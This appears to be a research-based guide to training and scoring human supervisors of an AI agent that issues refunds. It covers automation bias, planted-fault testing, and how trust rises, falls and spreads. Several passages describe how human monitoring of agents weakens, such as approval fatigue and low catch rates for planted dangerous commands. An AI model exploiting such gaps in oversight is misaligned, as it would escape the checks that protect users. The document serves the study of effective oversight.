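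Drivers' experience suggests what can happen without training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that people mostly learn about their car's driver-assistance features by using them, and that misunderstandings can arise after only a few trips. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts through a software update. Drivers received a written summary they could skip, and no training. Four months after the update, US regulators opened a new investigation of both the feature and the update. This doesn't show that training would have helped, but providing an optional summary and no training is a familiar way to introduce staff to new software.

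### Chosen examples and plain rules

People can also learn where a system tends to fail, so that they know when to doubt it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, describes a way to teach this for an AI that sorts items into categories. The learner works through nine examples chosen to show what the AI does well and badly.

1. She answers the question herself or leaves it to the AI.
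2. She sees the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. She sees two similar examples.
4. She writes one sentence that should help her to decide in such cases.

The last step was difficult. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that only half of the participants in this earlier work correctly described the AI's weak and strong areas. Those who did then performed significantly better than the rest.

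Mozannar and colleagues therefore had software write the rules. It looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should follow it. A language model then describes each group in plain words and corrects the description with counterexamples. The software values a rule by how much it would improve on people's present habits:

**gain = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make by following the rule**

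By this measure, teaching a refund team to check special offers has no value if the team already checks all of them, no matter how often the agent gets them wrong. A lesson about dates could be more useful, even if dates cause fewer errors.

When people used an AI to help spot traffic lights in blurred road images, those who had first learned rules for when to rely on it were 5.2% more accurate than those with no such training. The same kind of training had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with a language model. Showing them advice on when to use the model, without first teaching them the rules, made their answers less accurate.

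### Why the rules failed with a language model

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated three possible reasons why the teaching had seemed to fail: the language model's errors might follow no teachable pattern, the software might have missed the patterns, or the teaching might have worked but the researchers measured the wrong thing.

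To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they calculate two numbers.

- **Coverage** is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern.
- **The error ratio** is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of correct ones.

The shop's earlier figures show why a lesson needs both. Each day, 10% of the 50 special offers and 1% of the 150 ordinary refunds are wrong. A warning sign appears on half of the wrong refunds and 5% of the correct ones.

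| Lesson | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent gets refunds wrong" | 100% | 0.03 |
| "It gets special offers wrong" | 77% | 0.11 |
| "It gets special offers wrong when there is a warning sign" | 38% | 1.11 |

The broadest lesson covers every error but doesn't help the supervisor choose when to step in. The narrowest lesson is that a refund is more likely wrong than right, but it leaves out most of the errors. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. They accept that a lower minimum can make sense when mistakes have serious consequences or the system is very accurate. The shop needs a lower minimum to teach the lesson about special offers.

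Some errors did follow teachable patterns. On a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met the minimum for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 38% of its errors. Only one kind met it for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11% of errors. Both models are now out of date, and two models on one set of problems can't establish a trend. But if better agents make fewer errors that follow a pattern, learning the patterns will help staff catch a shrinking share of errors, and the team will depend more on checks that work for any refund, such as comparing the payment with the order.

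The software was a more likely cause. Mozannar's method did not accurately recover patterns the researchers already knew about. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, was more accurate, though results varied with the model and the type of question. A refund team can do the same with its own list of past errors, as long as someone checks the suggested patterns against the records.

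Whether the teaching worked also depended on how success was measured. In a user study, teaching helped people predict when the model would be wrong, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate. Someone may rightly suspect an algebra answer and still be unable to do the algebra. That suspicion wouldn't improve an exam score, but a refund supervisor can act on it by holding the payment and asking a colleague who knows the offer.

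These studies all concern systems that give a single answer. None tested whether people can learn to spot the step where an agent's run goes wrong.

### Simulators

Pilots practise engine failures in a simulator because an airline can't shut down an engine on a full passenger flight to see how the crew copes. An instructor there can choose the failure, repeat it, and stop to discuss what the crew noticed. The spacecraft experiments worked similarly and are reasonable evidence that simulated failures change how people check over the next few hours.

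A simple exercise is enough for the refund team. The team can load old tickets, including some that the agent got wrong, into the test copy it uses after updates, and let trainees approve or stop each refund. The copy should have the same screens as the real system, because a trainee who learns to find the order record with only a few windows open may not find it among eight.

Practice can also give trainees a false idea of how often the agent fails. A quarter of the practice refunds might be wrong, so that trainees see enough errors to learn from, compared with 2% at work. Under the decision rule, a supervisor who assumed a 25% error rate at work would check every refund where an error could cost more than £16, although the right limit is £208. The trainer should therefore state the real error rate at the end of practice, and the written limits should be based on that rate.

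Practice also cannot make up for a poorly designed display. Kahn and colleagues conclude from incidents involving Airbus and Boeing aircraft that display design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

### Planted faults

Airports also test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener learns that it was a test if she flags it, and sees what she missed if she lets the bag pass. Because the airport knows how many images were added, it can measure what share each screener finds. It can't do that for real weapons, because nobody counts the ones that get through.

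A shop can plant wrong refunds in the same way. Suppose a supervisor reads 125 refunds a week, of which two or three are wrong, and a colleague adds five more wrong ones. The share of wrong refunds rises from 2% to almost 6%, so she sees errors more often, and she finds out which planted ones she missed.

Planted faults also give the team an estimate of the errors it never sees:

**genuine errors ≈ genuine errors found ÷ share of planted errors found**

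If a supervisor finds 8 of 20 planted errors in a month (40%) and one genuine error a week, there are probably about 2.5 genuine errors a week. Having this estimate breaks the cycle in which missed errors make the agent look more reliable than it is. The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, which would mean between 1.6 and 4.5 genuine errors a week, even before allowing for luck in how many genuine errors she found. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

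The method carries several risks.

- **A planted refund could go out.** The software has to cancel it after the supervisor approves it and before the bank receives it.
- **She may dismiss a genuine error as a test.** She should treat every case as real, and the software should reveal a test only after she has acted.
- **She may learn to recognize the tests.** If every planted customer has an invented address, she will find the planted errors and miss the others. Altered copies of genuine tickets are harder to tell apart.
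- **She may look only for the planted kind.** The spacecraft experiments suggest that practice with double payments won't help much with misread dates.
- **She may resent it.** Staff should know in advance that the shop plants errors and what it does with the results.

### A course for the refund team

The following course takes about six and a half hours, spread over two weeks. It combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has tested them together.

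**1. Failure cards (one hour).** Trainees start with the agent's known failures, one card for each. The format comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), in which participants read cards with a failure's name, a definition and a short scenario, then judged how serious the failure would be and how easy to notice. The researchers used the cards to collect opinions, but the same questions can start a discussion. The team adds to each card the sign of the failure and the record that shows whether it happened. A card might read:

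> In a **double payment**, the agent pays one refund twice. For example, the payment tool times out after a £35 refund for a kettle, the agent tries again, and both payments go through. The sign is two equal payments to one customer within minutes. Staff can look for this in the payment system, since the agent's own report may mention only one payment.

**2. From examples to criteria (one hour).** Each trainee decides on a case, sees the correct answer and two similar cases, and writes a one-sentence rule. For a wrongly refused refund, she might write "Check the date when the day and month could be swapped." Half of the people in the earlier study wrote incorrect rules, so the trainer corrects the trainees' rules and compares them with the team's written criteria. The team adds any good rule that is missing.

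**3. Mixed practice (three hours, in two sittings).** Trainees work through 40 old refunds in random order, 10 of them wrong. The agent flagged only some of the wrong ones. A few of the correct ones look odd, so trainees can't score well just by being suspicious. For each refund, the trainee writes down the price paid and her own refund figure before she sees the agent's. After each case, she sees the correct answer and the record that shows it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends including known-wrong cases in training, but it states this as a principle and doesn't test it.

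**4. Test (90 minutes).** Trainees judge 40 new refunds and get no answers until the end. The test includes one kind of failure that the practice left out. If trainees catch the familiar errors but miss the new kind, they have learned only the errors they practiced, and the team should rely more on general checks and random audits. After the test, the trainer tells them how rare errors are in ordinary work.

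**5. Refreshers.** The team plants a few errors every week and discusses the missed ones once a month. After an update, it repeats the mixed practice with cases from the new version. The monthly interval is a guess. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more defects after seeing their results, but the study didn't track them at work afterward, and its figures suggest that alertness can fade after a single correct task.

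Whether the course pays for itself depends on how many more errors supervisors catch and how much each error costs. At £20 an hour, each trainee's time costs £130. If a colleague spends two days preparing the course for four people, that adds £80 per trainee, for a total of £210. If the course raises a supervisor's detection rate from 39% to 60%, and the refunds she reads each week include 2.5 wrong ones, she would catch about one more every two weeks. The course would then pay for itself in four weeks if each error costs £100, or in twenty weeks if each costs £20.

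### Scoring catches and needless interventions

A trainee supervising an AI agent that issues refunds can catch every error by stopping every refund, so a score that counts only caught errors rewards stopping too many. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures two kinds of mistake separately. Its participants made their own decision before seeing an AI's recommendation. When the two differed, the researchers recorded how often participants switched to a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) and how often they rejected a correct one (under-reliance).

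The refund test can measure how many wrong refunds a trainee stops and how many correct ones she stops needlessly. Checking a refund and then approving it takes time but isn't a needless intervention. Suppose two trainees, Asha and Colin, have these results.

| | Asha | Colin | Someone who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct refunds stopped, out of 30 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
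| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 88% | 75% |

The overall percentage is misleading because Asha scores lower on it than someone who never looks at the refunds, even though she catches nine errors out of ten.

Whether Asha or Colin is better for the shop depends on the size of the errors. About 20 in 1,000 refunds at work would be wrong. If the trainees kept their test rates, Asha would stop 18 of those 20 and 392 correct refunds, while Colin would stop 12 of the 20 and 33 correct refunds. Stopping a correct refund costs £10, and both trainees spend the same time checking.

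| Loss from each error | Asha's net saving | Colin's net saving |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | −£3,020 | £270 |
| £1,000 | £14,080 | £11,670 |

Colin is the better choice for errors below about £600 and Asha for larger ones. Both would probably stop fewer refunds at work than they did in the test, because they would expect fewer errors.

The two scores also show what each trainee needs to learn. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well a person tells wrong cases from correct ones from how ready she is to act. It compares the two rates on the scale of a bell curve:

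**d′ = z(share of wrong refunds stopped) − z(share of correct refunds stopped)**

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. Asha's is about 1.5 and Colin's about 2.1, so Colin is better at telling wrong refunds from correct ones, but he is more reluctant to stop them. If he were more willing to step in, with the same skill, he could stop 90% of wrong refunds while stopping about 21% of correct ones, roughly half of Asha's share. He needs a lower threshold for large refunds, which the written criteria can give him. Asha needs more practice telling the two apart. A lecture on the dangers of AI would probably make both of them stop more refunds without improving their d′.

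For each error a trainee misses, the trainer should also note whether the trainee didn't open the record that showed the fault, misread it, or saw the fault but corrected it wrongly. The figures the trainee wrote down during practice make this easy to see. If the order record shows £28 and she wrote £35, she needs help reading the record, not another reminder to open it.

Someone who catches six out of ten problems on one test could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the team should combine results from several tests and the planted errors before deciding that the person can't do the job.

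### A fair test of the course

A larger company could test whether such a course works by randomly choosing half of its supervisors to take it first and giving the others only a written warning. Both groups would then take the same test, and the second group would take the course afterwards. Each group would have to judge about 90 wrong refunds to detect a rise in the catch rate from 39% to 60% with reasonable certainty. Nine people could judge ten refunds each, but one person's results tend to be similar, so the company would need more than nine people per group.

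The test should include correct refunds alongside the planted errors, because staff who have only become more suspicious will also catch more errors. The company should compare the groups' results on the planted errors two months after the first group's course, before the second group takes it. The spacecraft experiments already found good results within a single session, so testing on the last afternoon of the course would only repeat that finding.

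## How is trust built up, and what do early errors do to it?

A supervisor's trust in the agent keeps changing after her few weeks of training, as she sees more of its work. In experiments, trust mostly rose slowly while a system worked well and dropped sharply when people noticed a failure. One study found no clear difference between the drops after early and late failures in a session. Early errors probably do more harm where people can stop using the system, because they then never see it do well again. Most of this evidence comes from older automation and from sessions that lasted minutes or hours. The main evidence from AI agents is a set of usage records, which show what people did but not how much they trusted the agent.

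### The loop between trust and reliance

Lee and See's chain from beliefs to trust to reliance is a loop, because how much the supervisor relies on the agent affects what she sees of its work next, and what she sees changes her beliefs about it.

A supervisor's trust or distrust of an agent can cut her off from the evidence she needs to judge it. If she distrusts the agent and settles every refund by hand, she won't find out that an update has fixed its trouble with dates. She also won't notice that it has started to get special offers wrong if she trusts it and approves refunds unread. Lee and See point out that people usually have to rely on a system before their trust in it can grow.

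Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two loops with opposite effects on trust. In the positive loop, a person sees a correct result, trusts the system a little more and checks it a little less. If nothing bad follows, she checks even less. The negative loop starts when she sees the system fail, and the researchers expected it to be much stronger than the positive one.

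People also adjust their trust to the conditions they are in. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went.

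| | Sunny drive | Rainy drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and reliance fell together, as the loop predicts. But the rainy drive changed several things at once, and the swerves were errors by the automation. Some of the lost trust may therefore be a reaction to poorer performance rather than to risk.

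### Do experienced users supervise better, or just approve more?

The longest record of people getting used to an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses use of its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent during a turn, the period from when it starts working to when it stops.

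| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

The figure of over 40% is for people who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users have become better at judging when to intervene.

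The figures could also mean that people got used to the agent and stopped looking closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported them under a heading that described experienced users as people who "don't intervene much more often". These users interrupted only four more turns in every hundred, but gave up approval altogether in about twice as many sessions.

These logs don't record how many errors the agent made or how many the users caught, so nobody can tell from them which reading is right. Users may also interrupt without having caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step alone.

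Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 8% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's. Even if every interruption caught an error, a new user who interrupted 5% of turns would catch 63% of the errors, and an experienced user who interrupted 9% would catch 45%. The experienced user would be supervising less effectively despite interrupting almost twice as often.

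Manual approval was the default, so some of the move away from it may just be people setting up the product as they like it, rather than coming to trust the agent more. People who disliked the agent may also have left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

Fewer interventions wouldn't settle the question either. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less supervision. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people may change their habits more slowly, or differently, in other kinds of work.

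### What a 93% approval rate shows

A widely reported figure seems to suggest that people approve agents' actions out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. It gives no sample, period or method for this figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. At face value, rejections fell from 7% to 3%, but without the methods it is impossible to say whether people's behaviour changed or only the way of counting.

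A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. If people reject 3% of commands, judging how careful they are requires knowing which commands they reject.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. So they don't approve everything by reflex, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

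Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, once in each session, replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command in 13.6% of cases. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the catch rate is so low that habit looks like the better explanation for prompts about single actions. A shop that asks its staff to approve every small refund would probably see something similar. The test is much weaker evidence about experienced users who have switched the prompts off and watch the agent work, because nobody planted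 errors for them.

The February logs also record an arrangement that is disappearing. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

Both interpretations can be true of the same person. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft, most of them with an automated aid. Over time, those with the aid checked fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still checking just over 90% of the ones they needed to verify a diagnosis. The researchers regard this as a sensible way to save effort. However, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at every reading they needed to verify it without taking in what the readings showed.

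### What one failure does to trust

The later experiment with 88 students, described earlier for its training effect, also measured trust. Reichenbach and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues published a fuller account in 2012, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The trust results come from the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours. Participants in these groups rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end.

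| | Aid failed only at the end | Aid failed at the start and the end |
|---|---|---|
| After training | High trust | High trust |
| First half hour | Trust rose | Trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses |
| Next hour | Trust stayed higher than in the other group | Trust recovered slowly |
| After the final failure | Trust fell slightly below its starting level | Trust fell again, but less than the first time |

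It took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. For students whose aid failed only at the end, one wrong diagnosis wiped out all the trust gained from twenty correct ones. This supports the idea that the negative loop is stronger.

The students who met an early failure later regained their trust in the system but kept up their checking. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects what people do for longer than it affects how much they say they trust the system.

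The experiment can't show whether an early failure damages trust more than a late one, because it stopped right after the late failure and didn't measure how quickly trust recovered, if at all.

### Early and late failures compared

Ebinger and colleagues designed their third drive to answer this question. The car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened about two and four minutes into the 15-minute drive for half of the drivers, and after about ten and twelve minutes for the other half. The researchers asked the drivers eight times how much they trusted the system at that moment.

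Drivers' trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each fall was measured against the driver's own rating just before the failure, because drivers who had built up more trust had more to lose. The researchers had expected early failures to do more damage, because new drivers would have a poorer mental model of the system and so be less likely to understand what had gone wrong.

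With 20 drivers in each group, the study could not estimate the effect of timing precisely. The spread of ratings is compatible with early failures reducing trust by 12 percentage points more than late ones, or with late failures reducing it by 19 points more. A very large effect of timing is therefore unlikely, at least in this setting, but a moderate one remains possible.

Ten seconds after the second early swerve, the drivers' trust was already rising, and it recovered fully before the drive ended. The researchers examined recovery only in the early group, since the late group had little driving left.

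Unlike the students, the drivers also relaxed their checking. They looked at the road more when the car swerved and returned to their videos once it drove normally. This is possibly because the students were clearly told to verify every diagnosis and could do so with a few clicks, whereas drivers who kept watching the road missed the video. If so, a refund team can keep its checking consistent as its trust in the agent changes by making checks short and a fixed part of the job.

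### Why the answer depends on when researchers ask

Two earlier studies of other kinds of automation reached opposite conclusions about whether early or late failures damage trust more. Ebinger and colleagues argue that both results may come from how the researchers measured trust.

In the study where late failures damaged trust more, people filled in a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure was still fresh. In the study where early failures damaged trust more, the researchers added up the changes in trust that people reported during the session. That total includes the whole period of low trust while people recover from an early failure, but it misses most of that period after a late failure because the session ends first.

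The refund team can reproduce this disagreement with one imaginary supervisor. She rates her trust in the agent out of ten at the end of each working day, and her rating is normally 8. It drops to 4 on the day she finds an error, then recovers by one point a day.

| | Error on day 2 | Error on day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when she finds the error | 4 points | 4 points |
| Rating on day 10 | 8 | 5 |
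| Average rating over the ten days | 7.0 | 7.3 |

She reacted in exactly the same way to early and late errors. But someone who asks her only on day 10 will conclude that late errors are worse, while someone who averages all ten ratings will conclude that early errors are.

Ebinger and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier data, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. It is still a good reason to be careful with staff surveys. A single survey mostly reflects how long ago the last error was, so a manager who wants to know how errors affect trust has to survey staff several times and record when the errors were discovered.

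### First impressions

Other research does suggest that people's first encounters with a system matter more than later ones. Nourani, King and Ragan (*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*, 2020) had people review an image classifier's answers. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some people saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end.

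People who knew the subject and saw the classifier's errors first trusted it less throughout. Those who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they went along. People who didn't know the subject relied on the classifier too much because they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021, *Second Chance for a First Impression?*) followed people over three sessions in one week as they used a recommendation system to search for housing. Trust in the system developed slowly, and first impressions strongly influenced it.

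These findings don't necessarily contradict the driving study. Ebinger's drivers had already spent half an hour with the automation before the third drive, so an "early" failure two minutes into that drive was not part of their first impression, although the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version. The driving study is also a single study in one simulator, and the other two studies concern systems that give advice and leave the action to the person.

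If the result about expertise carries over to agents, the person on the refund team best able to supervise the agent is also the most likely to turn against it. The colleague who has handled refunds for ten years is the most likely to notice its errors in the first week, while a newcomer who misses them may be happy with the agent.

### Errors that nobody notices

A study of an industrial robot seems at first to show that errors can increase trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares a robot's arm would move to. For 28 of them, drawn eyes or arrows on the robot's screen pointed to the square in advance. The other 14 saw a blank screen.

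The trials came in three short blocks. In the second block, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square twice. Trust fell after the first block, which had no errors, then rose after the second and again after the third.

The errors are unlikely to have caused the rise, because trust followed the same pattern among the people who saw a blank screen and no misleading signals. Only 9 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed that anything had gone wrong.

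Participants noticed that the robot's arm didn't move in a straight line. This was normal, but eleven took it for a fault, and one thought the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong square. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that trust fell because the movement looked wrong and rose as people got used to it.

Trust therefore depends on what people believe is an error, and they may be wrong. Suppose the agent refunds £23.34 for an item with a list price of £25 because it has correctly spread a £5 discount over three equally priced items. A supervisor who doesn't know the rule may think the agent is bad at arithmetic. The same supervisor may approve a wrong refund of exactly £25 and trust the agent a little more afterwards.

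An agent can make errors that go unnoticed for weeks, perhaps until a customer complains, whereas a driver notices immediately when a car swerves. Trust therefore depends more on when the team discovers an error than on when the agent made it, and the first month may seem smooth only because nobody has complained yet.

### Expectations, severity and known causes

Expectations may also explain why the students lost less trust after the aid's second failure than after its first, since by then they had seen it fail. The researchers had warned them beforehand that it could, but their trust still fell sharply after the first failure. Staff who have been told that an agent makes mistakes may therefore still lose trust sharply the first time they see it make one.

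The results may also conflict because the errors differed in severity. A car swerving into the next lane is more alarming than a robot harmlessly looking at the wrong square. None of these experiments varied severity while keeping the timing the same, so they can't show how much of the difference severity explains. An error of £5,000 would probably reduce trust more than one of £5, but a supervisor may lose more trust over a small error in an easy case than over a large one in a case she found difficult herself.

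Ebinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which failures affected trust less when drivers had an explanation for them. This is partly why they expected late failures to damage trust less than early ones. They found no clear difference, but that doesn't refute the idea that explanations help, because they didn't measure what the drivers understood, and a few more minutes of smooth driving may have taught the drivers nothing about why the car would swerve.

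Knowing the cause of an error is more useful to a supervisor if it helps her predict where the next one will occur, such as after a payment timeout. If she learns only that "the system had a problem", she can't tell which future refunds to doubt.

### When people can stop using the system

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do on a business course. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

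These people chose once and could then stop using the model. The students in the spacecraft simulation had to keep using their aid, and the drivers finished their drive in the same car. Both groups saw the system work properly again, and their trust recovered. This fits Lee and See's loop well, since people who stop relying on a system also stop seeing what it can do. But the ability to stop may not explain the difference, because the experiments differed in many other ways and none of them compared people who could stop with people who couldn't.

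A simple calculation shows how this could make early errors matter more, even if people react to every error in the same way. Suppose each supervisor notices every error, tracks what share of the agent's refunds have been right so far, and goes back to doing refunds by hand if that share drops below 90%.

- **An error on the fifth refund:** The agent has got four out of five right, or 80%. She stops using it, and her opinion stays at 80%.
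- **An error on the fortieth refund:** The agent has got 39 out of 40 right, or 97.5%. She carries on.

Under this rule, she gives up if any of the first nine refunds is wrong. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, about one supervisor in six (17%) will see an error that early and give up. If a much worse agent gets 10% wrong, 39% of supervisors will still see nine correct refunds in a row and may well think it is excellent. One morning's refunds are far too few to tell the two agents apart.

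The refund team can reduce the role of luck by agreeing on a trial before anyone starts. For example, each of four supervisors could use the agent for 100 small refunds, check every one before payment, and record the result in a shared list. The team would wait until the list is complete to decide whether the agent is good enough. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, each supervisor has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error during the trial. The manager should tell them this on the first day. They may still be disappointed by the first error, but they will have a reason to continue.

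The shared list matters because each supervisor sees only part of the agent's work. By chance, one may find four errors in her 100 refunds while a colleague finds none, and they will form different opinions of the same agent. The combined record of 400 refunds is a better guide than either opinion.

A trial is a reason to keep observing the agent, but not to tolerate serious errors. The team's written criteria for pausing the agent still apply, even if the trial is unfinished.

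## How does distrust spread through a team, and can trust be repaired?

Staff can come to distrust an agent that has done nothing wrong. They may doubt it because a neighbouring part of the system failed, because they read about another AI's mistake, or because a colleague complained about it. Experimental evidence supports all three, but it comes mostly from students, online respondents and teams formed for a study. Trust can recover, especially when the system goes on to work well. Apologies and promises have helped in short experiments but did not fully restore trust after repeated failures. Whether a team should trust an agent again depends on whether the cause of the failure has gone.

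### From one faulty part to its neighbours

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one opinion of the whole system (system-wide trust) rather than keep a separate opinion of each (component-specific trust).

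*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments with four gauges and then eight, in which distrust of a single unreliable aid still spread to the rest. Some general caution is understandable with only two gauges, because the bad aid is half the system, but in these experiments it was a smaller share. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread more distrust than missed problems did.

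Rice and his co-authors also ran two online surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people also trusted the plane's other devices less, including the autopilot and the landing gear. In the second, 120 people imagined a trip in a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning similarly reduced trust in devices such as the brakes. People who said they felt negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the other devices, while age, income and knowledge of automation did not predict the loss of trust. However, the researchers asked about these feelings after the story, which may have influenced the answers.

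Distrusting other parts of a system after one fails can be rational. If an aircraft's oxygen masks drop by mistake, the cause may be poor maintenance, and the same mechanics may look after the landing gear. Distrust should extend to the parts that could fail for the same reason, and no further. If the refund agent pays twice because the payment tool times out, staff should immediately check any agent that pays suppliers through the same tool, but they don't need to check one that writes product descriptions.

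Experienced operators may be better at judging each agent separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports a simulator experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each flew six scenarios with four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors, but the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly.

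Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. They also had to look for errors in every drone and choose one for a strike, which required comparing the drones. The people watching two gauges had a second task that competed for their attention. It is therefore unclear whether the pilots' experience or their task explains the different results. A refund team can at least copy the task by recording errors separately for each agent and each kind of refund.

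### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 online studies, with 3,724 people in total, on what people conclude about one algorithm when they learn that another has failed. In a typical study, participants read that Michigan had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the error, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Arkansas.

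People expected more errors from the next algorithm than from the next person. This difference also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technical fields, and it didn't vary with scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms.

The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. To test this, they told some participants that the systems in different states had very little in common.

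| Expected likelihood of errors (1 to 7) | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Told that they have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

This almost closed the gap, which supports the explanation. But the message also told participants outright that these algorithms would be hard to group together, so some may have answered as it suggested. Because everyone read about a failure, the studies can't show how much the news lowered people's opinion of the next algorithm.

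In another study, people expected errors to be less likely when a person would make the final decision with help from the second algorithm (4.30) than when an algorithm would decide alone (5.39). After a failure, an organisation could easily reassure people by telling them that a person will make the final decision. That reassurance is justified only if the person catches the algorithm's errors, and the programmers in the coding-agent study missed most of the silent defects.

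The government systems probably differed, since agencies build their own or buy from various contractors. A shop's agents may have different names but run on the same language model, which makes it more reasonable to expect them to fail alike. After a failure, the manager should tell staff which agents share the model, tool, instructions or data that caused it.

### From one colleague to another

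People can also distrust an agent they have never seen fail. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report, offers its committee's judgment that trust depends partly on reputation, and therefore on gossip. More recent studies of human-AI teams support this.

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies, an online experiment with people who had work experience and an observational study with a physically embodied AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. The link disappeared when participants saw the teammate as less trustworthy.

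*Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in interviews with 36 people who had worked in a three-member team with an AI. Trust and distrust both spread more readily when they came from a trustworthy teammate. On the refund team, the colleague with ten years' experience will probably have the most influence. She may also be the first to distrust the agent, because she notices its errors soonest.

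In a laboratory experiment with 40 participants, Duan and others paired up teams of two people and an AI for simulated reconnaissance flights. Distrust of an AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. People formed their opinion of their own team's AI by working with it, but distrust of the other team's AI spread mainly by word of mouth. Forty people is a small sample, especially when they influence one another.

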